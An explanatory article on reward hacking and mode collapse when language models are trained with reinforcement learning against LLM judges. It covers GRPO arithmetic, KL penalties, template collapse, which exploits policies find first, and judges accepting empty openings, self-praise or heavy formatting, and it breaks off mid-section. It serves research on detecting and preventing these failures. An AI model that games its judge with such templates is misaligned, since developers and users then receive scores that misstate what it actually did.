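# Reward hacking by mode collapse under an LLM judge: templates, what the judge is shown, and keyword summaries

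## Training a language model on another model's scores

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve a language model that can already write. The model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In many recent training runs, the scorer is a second language model prompted to act as a grader. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and the grader an *LLM judge*, and they use the judge's score as the *reward*. In one characteristic failure, the policy settles on nearly the same high-scoring answer for every input, and the reward climbs while the answers lose their connection to the material they should describe.

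Suppose the policy has to write one sentence describing a document, such as a town council's report on a footbridge that closed after a flood. A good description mentions the bridge and the flood, and perhaps the cost of repair. Many different sentences would be acceptable, so the task has no answer key, and a developer might use a judge instead.

### One training step

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. The same document therefore yields different sentences on different attempts. Each attempt during training is called a *rollout*. A setting called the *sampling temperature* controls how random the draw is. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often, and a low one sharpens them. At zero, the model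 always picks the most probable token.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a typical version of the loop in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on medical and scientific questions. For each question, they sampled 16 responses at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini score each one. They then used these scores to update the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

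GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group. Say the policy writes four sentences about the footbridge report and the judge gives them 8, 6, 5 and 5, for an average of 6. The update makes the tokens of the first sentence more likely and those of the last two less likely, and leaves the second roughly where it was. A rollout's *advantage* is how far it scored above or below the baseline, which here is the group's average (GRPO also rescales this difference by the spread of the group's scores). Older methods estimated the baseline with a separate model, often as large as the policy. GRPO calculates it from the group's scores instead, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains.

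The judge usually scores the whole answer at once. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *Grad2Reward* that this gives every token the same credit. If a high-scoring sentence about the footbridge opens with a stock phrase, training reinforces the phrase as much as the words about the flood.

Developers often add a brake. The *KL penalty* is a cost for moving away from the model that training started from, measured by how much the two models' probabilities differ (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, the two statisticians after whom the measure is named). A coefficient, beta, sets how heavily the cost counts against the reward. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used a beta of 0.05. The brake is optional. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of models with open weights and training data, had no KL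 penalty at all, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

### Why a model does the grading, and what it receives

A short program can score answers when an answer key exists. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes rule-based matching as particularly effective when the answer has a fixed, easily matched form, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. For code, a program can run test cases. Medical advice, creative writing and the footbridge sentence have no answer key or test cases.

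The older solution was to collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that such a reward is at best a proxy for the real objective, and that training can over-optimise it. Gunjal and colleagues add that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. An LLM judge needs only a prompt, but its score is still a proxy for the real objective.

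Judges come in several forms, and for the footbridge sentence the differences are concrete.

The simplest judge gives each answer a single score. Its prompt contains the task, the answer and a request for a rating, commonly from 1 to 10. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) lists the known problems with this method: scores are inconsistent from prompt to prompt, wordy or fluent answers score higher than they should, and the policy can learn to exploit the rating.

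A rubric breaks the score into separate criteria. For the council report, these might be whether the sentence names the structure and whether it gives the reason for the closure. The judge answers yes or no to each, and the reward is the share of criteria met, usually weighted. *Compute as Teacher* argues that a model can more easily give consistent answers to narrow questions than to "Is this response good?" In *Rubrics as Rewards*, each prompt had its own rubric of 7 to 20 items, with a weight of 1.0 for essential items and 0.3 for optional ones. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts, which did worse because generic criteria miss what a particular prompt requires. This result matters for reward hacking because a generic answer can satisfy a generic criterion.

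Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't assess the reasoning behind a correct answer, which a rubric can grade.

A judge can instead compare the answer with a *reference answer* that a person or a stronger model wrote. *VerifyBench* (2025) defines a reference-free reward as one that depends on the question and the response, and a reference-based reward as one that also depends on the reference. The judge prompt in *TruthRL* (2025) tells the model to treat the reference as always correct and to return 1 or 0. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses reference outputs to guide the judge on tasks with many possible good answers, and the model under training judges its own work.

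The judge can also check the answer against the *source*, the material the answer is supposed to reflect, which is the council report in the running example. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar prompt that contained a Reddit post, a person's summary of the post and the policy's summary, and asked which summary was better. They used this prompt only to evaluate finished models, never as the reward.

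The *judge's view* is all the information about the input that a developer puts in the judge's prompt. It may be the full source, a reference answer, a short summary or nothing, and it largely determines which bad answers the judge can detect.

The form of the reward affects what training achieves. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations graded with physicians' rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others. Training on a single score gave a test result of 23.9%, and training on comparison with a reference answer gave 31.7%. Rubrics written by a model that saw reference answers gave 35.9%, and rubrics written without them gave 32.0%. So question-specific rubrics alone accounted for about two thirds of the 12-point gain over a single score, and the reference answers added the rest. However, the researchers used gpt-4o-mini as the judge in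 both training and their main evaluations, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's biases could look better than it was. An *independent judge*, one that never serves as the reward, guards against this.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, kept a separate, stronger model for evaluation. They sampled eight answers per question and compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Coarse verdicts produce ties. If six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs tie, and a group in which all eight tie provides no training signal for GRPO. Ratings reduced ties in all eight of their settings and led to higher average test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons. The ratings were not consistently more accurate than the verdicts, so a judge's usefulness for training apparently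 doesn't depend only on its accuracy.

### Reward hacking, templates and mode collapse

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case from training on factual questions, where a weaker judge may accept an overlong wrong answer as correct and so mislead the policy from then on. A bad answer that the judge rewards is a *false positive*. The update cannot distinguish it from a good answer with the same score, so it pushes the policy towards both.

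Some false positives work for only one document, while others work for nearly all of them. For example, the policy might call the council's footbridge report a clear and careful account of a matter of local importance. That description would be equally true of a school budget or a study of traffic noise, and a judge that can't see the source has little reason to mark it down. If the policy reuses the sentence for every document, the sentence has become a *template*, which is a fixed wording, layout or answer pattern that does not depend on the input. A policy that always names a topic, then praises the method, then mentions implications is also using a template, even if the wording varies.

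*Mode collapse* occurs when a policy's outputs concentrate on one or a few kinds of answer. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated web essay, lists everyday signs of it, such as chatbot prose that all sounds alike and models that drift into rhyme when asked for unrhymed poems. The essay suggests that the problem persists because the typical answer often gets better, and the loss of variety shows only when someone looks at many outputs together.

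Mode collapse and reward hacking can occur separately. A policy that pads every answer with different irrelevant detail is hacking the reward without collapsing, while one that learns a dull but reliable format may have collapsed to some degree and still improved at the task. The problem is worst when they occur together and the policy learns a template that scores highly but describes nothing.

### Two ways of losing variety

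"Collapse" covers two different observations. A policy may write the same sentence sixteen times when asked for sixteen descriptions of one document, such as the footbridge report, or it may write the same sentence for each of sixteen unrelated documents. Only the second shows that the policy is ignoring its input, because a sentence could be an excellent description of one document but not of sixteen unrelated ones.

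Recent evidence of lost variety mostly concerns answers to the same input. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. Their measures included the Vendi Score, which estimates how many meaningfully different answers a set contains. It fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the fully trained ones, while variety in wording held steady or rose, so the models were expressing the same content in different words. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 16 answers contained only about 1.3 meaningfully different ones. Yet one of these models solved 93% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, so its answers almost certainly depended on the question. Low variety for one input is also not necessarily caused by the reward. In the models trained to reason at length, most of the loss came earlier, when they learned to imitate written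 examples.

Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts and measured *per-input diversity* (among the summaries of one post) and *across-input diversity* (among single summaries of different posts). Compared with a model that had only imitated examples, reinforcement learning cut per-input diversity sharply on two of three measures. Across-input diversity also fell, but much less. They took this smaller drop as evidence of mode collapse across inputs. When the same reward model picked the best of 16 summaries from the imitation-trained model, without further training, across-input diversity did not fall on those two measures, so the reward model alone does not explain the loss. These results are only suggestive for LLM judges, because the reward came from a trained reward model and the effect was small.

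A sharper way to draw the line comes from Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*. Write X for the input and Z for the text that the model produces. The total variety of the text, its entropy H(Z), splits exactly into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The term H(Z|X) is the variety that remains once the input is fixed. The term I(X;Z), the mutual information, is how much the text reveals about which input produced it. Since the two can move independently, there are four possible states, here applied to the running example:

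| | The text depends on the document | The text ignores the document |
|---|---|---|
| **Varied answers to one document** | Several different sentences about the footbridge | Empty praise in many different wordings |
| **Near-identical answers to one document** | The same accurate sentence about the footbridge each time | One stock sentence for every document |

Wang and colleagues call the top right cell *template collapse*. A developer who monitors only the variety of answers to each prompt will miss it, because that variety stays high. To test for it, they compute the probability the model assigns to a text given each input in a batch, then guess that the text came from the input that gives the highest probability. With 64 inputs and complete template collapse, the guess is right about 1.6% of the time, no better than chance.

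In their training runs, this kind of measure fell well before task performance did, while the variety of outputs for each input stayed high. Across runs, the best version of the measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final success, while the entropy measures had slightly negative correlations, between −0.11 and −0.14. Since +0.39 is only moderate, the measure can warn of a problem but is a poor substitute for checking the answers. The experiments examined the reasoning that models wrote before acting in puzzles, web shopping and similar tasks, and the rewards came from the tasks themselves. They establish that text can lose its connection to its input during reinforcement learning, but not how often an LLM judge causes this.

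The basic GRPO comparison does not directly counteract that drift. It ranks sentences about the footbridge only against each other, not against what the policy wrote about the school budget. Repetition across documents therefore lowers the reward only if the judge can tell that a sentence fits its document badly.

### Templates and copies

A policy can also learn to copy. Given the council report, it returns the report's opening line or strings together the report's most prominent phrases. A judge may score this too highly, as it may a template, if it treats closeness to the source as a sign of a good description. Unlike a template, the copy changes with every document. It would do extremely well in the matching exercise, since few texts identify a document better than a piece of it, and across-input diversity would be about as high as that of the documents themselves.

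Templates and copying therefore need different checks. Comparing the policy's answers with one another reveals a template, even without the documents, but detecting copying requires comparing each answer with its source. A policy can also combine the two by inserting a few phrases from each document into a fixed frame. A search for identical answers then finds nothing, because the answers differ, though only in the borrowed phrases.

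## How training concentrates a policy on one template

A template can take over a policy through ordinary updates, and the arithmetic of GRPO sets how hard each update pushes.

### Eight rollouts, one template

For a rollout with reward r, GRPO calculates the advantage as

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight sentences about the council's report. Seven are attempts to describe the footbridge, and a strict judge finds fault with each and gives it 0. The eighth is the template, which calls the report a clear and careful account of a matter of local importance, and the judge gives it 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the template's advantage is about +2.65 and each other sentence's is about −0.38. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight in the standard deviation, which gives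 +2.47 and −0.35.) The update pushes the template up seven times as hard as it pushes each of the other sentences down.

The balance shifts as the template spreads through the group:

| Templates among the eight rollouts | Advantage of each template | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none left |

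When seven of the eight samples in a group use the template, training suppresses the one remaining sentence about the footbridge as strongly as it first promoted the template. When all eight use it, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer pushes the policy towards the template or away from it.

A policy that produces the template 99.9% of the time writes something else in fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight, so training rarely has a better sentence to compare with the template. If the template already earns the maximum score, even a perfect description of the footbridge can only tie with it and gets an advantage of zero.

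Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the judge's mistake. If the template scores 0.51 and the seven other sentences score 0.50, the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38. Real scores are rarely that tidy, and differences among the other seven would dilute the effect, but the judge doesn't have to overrate a template by much. (Whether this makes GRPO more exploitable than other algorithms is a separate question.)

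Advantages can also be zero when the policy's answers differ but the judge gives them the same score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues compared judges that check each rubric criterion in a separate call with judges that check all the criteria at once. Using a single call increased the proportion of completely tied groups in all eight settings and led to better test scores in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller of the two judges more lenient. So a developer who sees many tied groups has to read the answers to tell whether the policy is repeating itself or the judge is failing to distinguish between answers.

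GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same document, but every document updates the same network. Any document in the training set can therefore reinforce a stock sentence that fits them all, while a sentence about the footbridge in a council's report can be reinforced only by that report. This may explain why a policy that finds a template for one document would soon use it for the rest, though this is an inference from how training works, not a measurement.

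### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, training maximises the expected reward minus beta times the policy's divergence from the starting model. For each document x, the best possible policy under this objective gives answer y the probability

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (The objective equals a constant minus beta times the divergence between the policy and π\*, so it peaks when the two coincide.) In words, the optimum keeps the starting model's preferences and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

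If the starting model writes a template 1% of the time, and that template scores 0.5 above every alternative, training with a beta of 0.05 multiplies the template's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. Its share of answers rises from 1% to about 99.6%. With a beta ten times larger, 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of only exp(1), or about 2.7, and the share rises to about 2.7%. The template reaches half of all answers at a beta of roughly 0.11.

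The starting probability also matters, but less. A template that starts at 0.01% instead of 1% still ends up with about 69% of answers at a beta of 0.05. A high enough score can raise the probability of any answer except one the starting model never writes, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on whatever scores highest.

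These figures describe the policy at the end of complete training, and a real run may stop long before that. They are also calculated for a raw reward. GRPO first divides rewards by their spread, so the same beta can constrain the policy weakly in one run and strongly in another. Kirk and colleagues, for example, used a beta of 0.05 with a trained reward model that had its own scale, and their policy did not collapse to anywhere near 99.6%.

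### Which template the policy finds

A judge may overrate dozens of stock answers, but the policy can learn only from those it writes. The first template to spread should therefore be one that the policy already writes fairly often and the judge accepts fairly often.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction that they could record before training. They define a pattern's *exposure* as the number of rewarded copies to expect in one training step:

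exposure = responses per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

The researchers used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, as the policy and had it solve mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judges saw the correct answer as a reference. The researchers measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 known families of worthless answers, ranging from nearly empty text to bare claims of being correct, on a fixed set of 471 problems.

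Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 sampled responses fell into any of the 14 pattern families. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been about 70 times lower than that of any pattern the policies later exploited first. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these doses across three starting models so that every pattern appeared at every dose.

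They then did 36 main training runs of 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. In 12 of these runs the policy began to exploit a pattern, and each time it started with the pattern of highest exposure. This first pattern was the judge's most accepted in only 6 of the 12 runs and the policy's most frequent in only 2, and in 5 runs it was neither.

Six further runs each compared a pattern that the starting policy produced more often with one that the judge accepted more often. In one run, the starting policy claimed authority in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted 61% of those. It asserted without support that it was correct in only 0.6%, but the judge accepted 90% of those. At 256 responses per step, the exposure, or expected number of accepted answers per step, was about 3.3 for the claim of authority and 1.4 for the assertion of correctness.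 The claim of authority took hold first, at step 60. Lyu and colleagues had predicted step 82, with a range of 44 to 153. In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure took hold first, at a step within the predicted range.

In the main runs, exploitation began at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure, as expected if a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before it spreads. The patterns that spread had received between 234 and 804 rewards.

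A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was almost useless for predicting this risk. One verifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's real attempts at the problems, compared with 0.933 for the original model its developers built it from. Yet on hard problems, policies exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in one. The verifier accepted one nearly empty answer on 63% of problems, while the original model accepted it on 13%. Ordinary test sets contain few answers like this, so wrongly accepting them barely lowers a judge's accuracy score.

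#### Hard problems, takeovers and patches

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. The way advantages are calculated within each group may explain this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted template earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems. Without division by the standard deviation, the ratio would still be about two to one. The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference.

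By the same reasoning, a template becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. In one run, the template predicted to dominate had a 30% acceptance rate, compared with 26% for the starting policy's answers as a whole, and it never spread.

That minimum rises during training, and the first template may not last. In three of the six competition runs, the second pattern replaced the first by step 300, even though its exposure before training was low. Each time, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. Once the first template fills most of a group, the group's average approaches that template's acceptance rate, and only something the judge accepts even more often can gain. So a policy may start with a convenient template and then move to one the judge accepts more often, if it still writes that one occasionally.

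Blocking a single pattern didn't help much. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern automatically rejected, and in all four the policy still exploited a pattern that wasn't blocked. In the two runs where they blocked the policy's original favourite, exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure predicted which pattern the policy would favour in three of the four runs, while the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted it in none.

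The study provides strong evidence about the order in which a policy exploits known patterns, but much weaker evidence about how often collapse happens in practice. All the runs used one small policy, the researchers planted every pattern, and policies without planted patterns did not collapse within 300 steps. A reference answer also made it clear that the patterns were worthless. For the footbridge sentence, a template would probably start from a much better position, because language models write vague praise without planting.

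### Planting the bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, approached the problem from the other side. They left the policy alone and planted known flaws in the judge. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

training reward = ordinary score + α × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific output format. Because the researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, they could see when the policy began earning the bonus at the expense of the task. The ordinary score also comes from an LLM judge with its own flaws, so it only approximates answer quality.

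Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on general instructions and on health questions, with one planted bias per run. In six of eight runs, the reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The other two runs showed no hacking. They suspect that the policy produced blessings in the instruction tasks, or the required format in the health answers, too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them. This explanation would fit the idea of exposure, but they did not test it.

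They separate two properties of a bias. *Discoverability* is how soon the policy finds it, and *exploitability* is how fast the behaviour spreads afterwards. To explain discoverability, they check whether the feature appeared more often in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 training steps. They express this as an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means it did.

| Task | Planted preference | Step at which hacking began | Early odds ratio |
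|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Output format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

Within each task, a higher ratio went with an earlier start. A plausible reason is that GRPO gives credit to whole answers, so a feature that often appears in good answers becomes more common before the policy has learned anything about the bonus. The pattern is looser across tasks, where similar ratios of 0.86 and 0.91 went with starts at steps 301 and 91. There were also only six runs, and the ratio does not measure the feature's initial frequency, which mattered a great deal in the experiments with planted patterns.

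Exploitability seems to depend on whether the policy can produce the feature. When told directly to include each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts for three of them but only 66% for the output format. After hacking began in training, the other features spread quickly within 100 steps, while the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. That rise took about as long whether the bonus size α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a bigger bonus doesn't push the policy proportionally harder, although it did help policies find the biases sooner.

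The damage from reward hacking varied with the planted bias and the task. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The self-praise run fell to 36.1, but the planted-words run reached 44.4 and the blessings run 43.2, so a policy can hack its reward and still improve a little at the task. On the instruction tasks, all three hacked policies scored below the untrained model.

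These runs show habits spreading across answers, but they don't establish that the answers collapsed. A health answer that ends with a blessing may still depend closely on the question. But such habits are parts of templates, and they are as hard to see in a single answer as a whole template is. Wang and colleagues gave automated monitors the training logs but not the ordinary score. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. An agent that compared early and late answers found all six, and its estimates of when each habit started were off by 20 steps on average.

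### Varied wording, no link to the input

*RAGEN-2*, by a different group, examines template collapse, in which the wording stays varied but no longer depends on the input. Wang and colleagues studied multi-turn agents, which repeatedly write some reasoning, take an action and see the result. They propose that the collapse occurs when the reward carries little information, as when all the scores in a group are nearly equal.

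The update has two parts. One comes from the reward. The other comes from *regularisers*, such as the KL penalty and the *entropy bonus*, an extra incentive to keep probabilities spread over many possible continuations. A short proof in *RAGEN-2* limits the first part:

size of the reward's push ≤ C × √(variance of the rewards for that input)

where C depends on the policy and not on the rewards. When the researchers sorted training inputs by reward variance and measured both parts, the reward's push grew with the variance while the push from the regularisers stayed the same. On inputs with nearly equal rewards, what remained of the reward's push carried almost no useful signal, and the regularisers, which act in the same way on every input, dominated the update. Wang and colleagues count both as noise, because neither teaches the policy anything about the task. An entropy bonus favours different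 wordings but does not require them to have anything to do with the document. This is how variety can survive while dependence on the input fades.

The argument is more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty, because the penalty pulls the policy back towards a starting model that presumably did respond to its input. An appendix to *RAGEN-2* shows that staying close to that model also limits how much the policy's dependence on its input can change, though the limit is too loose to be useful in practice.

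#### Measuring dependence on the input

A small example shows why entropy doesn't detect the problem. Suppose there are 64 documents, and for each one the policy picks one of 16 equally likely sentences.

If each of 64 documents has its own 16 sentences, the variety for a given document, H(Z|X), is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Each sentence identifies its document exactly, so the mutual information I(X;Z) is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If all the documents share the same 16 stock sentences, H(Z|X) is still 4 bits, but I(X;Z) is 0. A monitor that tracks only H(Z|X) would show 4 bits in both cases.

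Real texts have too many possible wordings for a direct calculation, so Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information from the policy's own probabilities. They take each text in a batch and compare two numbers:

estimate = log p(text | its own input) − log (average of p(text | input) over all inputs in the batch)

The estimate is the difference between the two terms, averaged over the batch and usually divided by the length of the text. For a sentence about the footbridge, the first term is much larger than the second, because few other documents would lead the policy to write it. For vague praise, the two terms are almost equal, so the estimate is close to zero. The calculation needs no second model. The guessing test described earlier, which tries to match each text to its input, uses the same probabilities.

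The formula also explains why copying goes undetected. A sentence copied from the council's report is very likely given that report and very unlikely given the school budget, so its estimate is high whether or not it is a good description. A stock frame with a few borrowed words is nearly as hard to detect. The name of the bridge alone may match the text to its document, although the estimate per token will fall as the stock part gets longer. A policy that copies half the time and uses a pure template the other half is easier to detect, since *RAGEN-2* proves that mixing in a share α of input-independent text reduces the mutual information to at most (1 − α) times its previous value.

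The paper's own results show why the measure should not be treated as a score for quality. In one set of experiments on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the researchers compared rules for choosing which inputs to train on. A rule based on text length gave the highest matching accuracy, 91%, but its success rate peaked at only 16%, and training later collapsed. Another rule gave the highest success rate, 45%, with a matching accuracy of only 36%.

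#### Training on inputs with informative rewards

Wang and colleagues split the Sokoban inputs into four groups by reward variance and trained a separate policy on each to test the role of that variance. Success rates were 21.1% and 19.5% in the two high-variance groups, and 10.7% and 11.0% in the two low-variance groups. The mutual-information measure fell from 0.95 in the highest-variance group to 0.73 in the lowest. These results support a causal role for reward variance, but a policy also learns less from low-variance inputs, which would reduce success even without any template.

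Their remedy is to drop the inputs with the least reward variance before each update. With PPO, this raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks by 6.9 points. With GRPO, it raised success by 9.0 points on Sokoban but lowered it by 3.0 on FrozenLake, a navigation task. Filtering worked best when some inputs had much more informative rewards than others. Changing the entropy bonus and the KL penalty mostly affected how varied the reasoning was and did little to make it depend more on the input.

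With task rewards like these, a difference in reward usually meant a difference in success, but under an LLM judge it may mean only that one of the answers is a template. The group with one overrated template and seven zeros has high variance, so the filter would keep it. Once all eight answers were the template, the variance would be zero and the filter would discard the group. The filter could therefore help the policy find a template faster, then drop the documents on which the policy had already collapsed.

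## Which templates judges overpay

Lyu and colleagues had to plant worthless patterns before their policies exploited any, but policies in other training runs found templates on their own. The judge sometimes mistook the start of a solution for quality, and at other times an orderly layout or a persuasive claim that the answer was good.

### Empty openings

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a nearly total collapse in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. They used REINFORCE, an older relative of GRPO, with four rollouts per question and a light KL penalty (beta = 0.01).

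The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The finished policy answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with the same short phrase and another 3% with a second one. Both phrases introduce reasoning that never follows. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's answers as correct.

Since REINFORCE doesn't rank answers within a group, collapse evidently doesn't require GRPO's group comparison. The policy probably found this template easily because models often begin worked solutions with such a phrase, so it only had to learn to stop there. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often the untrained policy did so.

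#### How often judges accept them

To see whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues prepared ten worthless responses. Four were nearly empty, and six were stock openings in several languages. They submitted each one as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks, so every "yes" from a judge was a false positive. The general-purpose judges had instructions to reject unclear or incomplete solutions.

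The table shows eight of the twelve judges. The "highest" column gives the worst rate for any single response on any one benchmark. The last column gives each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
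| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Specialised 7B judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Repaired 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted worthless responses more than four times as often. The rates also varied by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the worthless responses on mixed-subject questions and 28.2% on competition mathematics, while GPT-4o accepted 21.5% on school arithmetic and 3.6% on competition mathematics. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may have quite different rates.

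Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models judging with the correct answer in front of them accept empty answers because they solve the question themselves, then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt. For Qwen2.5-72B, the false-positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, it only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so self-solving can't be the whole explanation.

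Having the judge reason in writing and taking a majority vote over five verdicts didn't reliably help either. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

#### Training a judge on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues then repaired the weakness with additional training data. They started from 160,000 graded answers that the developers of the specialised judge in the table had used. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which typically restates the task, for instance by noting that the solver has to find an average. They labelled all these sentences as wrong and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the original and new data combined.

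The new judge accepted almost none of the ten worthless responses, although the researchers had kept them out of its training data. A version built on a 32-billion-parameter model accepted them 0.8% of the time on average. The new judge also agreed with people about as well as before, so it hadn't simply become harsher on every answer.

The truncated sentences account for only part of this improvement. The specialised judge, trained from the same 7B model on the same 160,000 examples but without the truncated sentences, already averaged 1.1%. Adding them mainly lowered the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

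These figures also come from a fixed set of responses, while a policy in training keeps trying new ones. Worthless openings are easy to vary, so a list of forbidden phrases would miss many of them. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to three of the original openings and tried six of them on GPT-4o. On average, GPT-4o accepted these on 5% to 26% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Training on truncated answers should generalise better than a list, because the judge learns to reject an opening with no answer after it, but testing this properly would require training a policy against the repaired judge.

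### Layout

A template can also contain a full-length answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports one such case, discovered by accident in a comparison of four reward mixtures on four models (16 runs). The run that looked wrong trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o grading each answer against a reference.

Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct rose from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the policy never trained on. On HotpotQA, it rose from about 30% to about 95%.

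The policy had not learned the facts. Su took a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training and checked whether each answer contained the reference or its main words. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the reference, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. Of the answers marked correct, 85% lacked it. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the answers marked correct, but its table shows that it is a share of all answers.) The check is crude, since an answer can mention the right words and still be wrong. The post also doesn't explain why the training curve reached about 95% when the figure for the final sample was 31.3%. The judge clearly rewarded too many answers, but how many is uncertain.

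The visible change was in layout. On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's answers had section headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section of invented background information, compared with at most 13%. The answers were also longer and had more bullet points and bold text. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five times, between 32% and 34% passed each time, so random grading errors don't explain the result.

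#### How much was due to the layout

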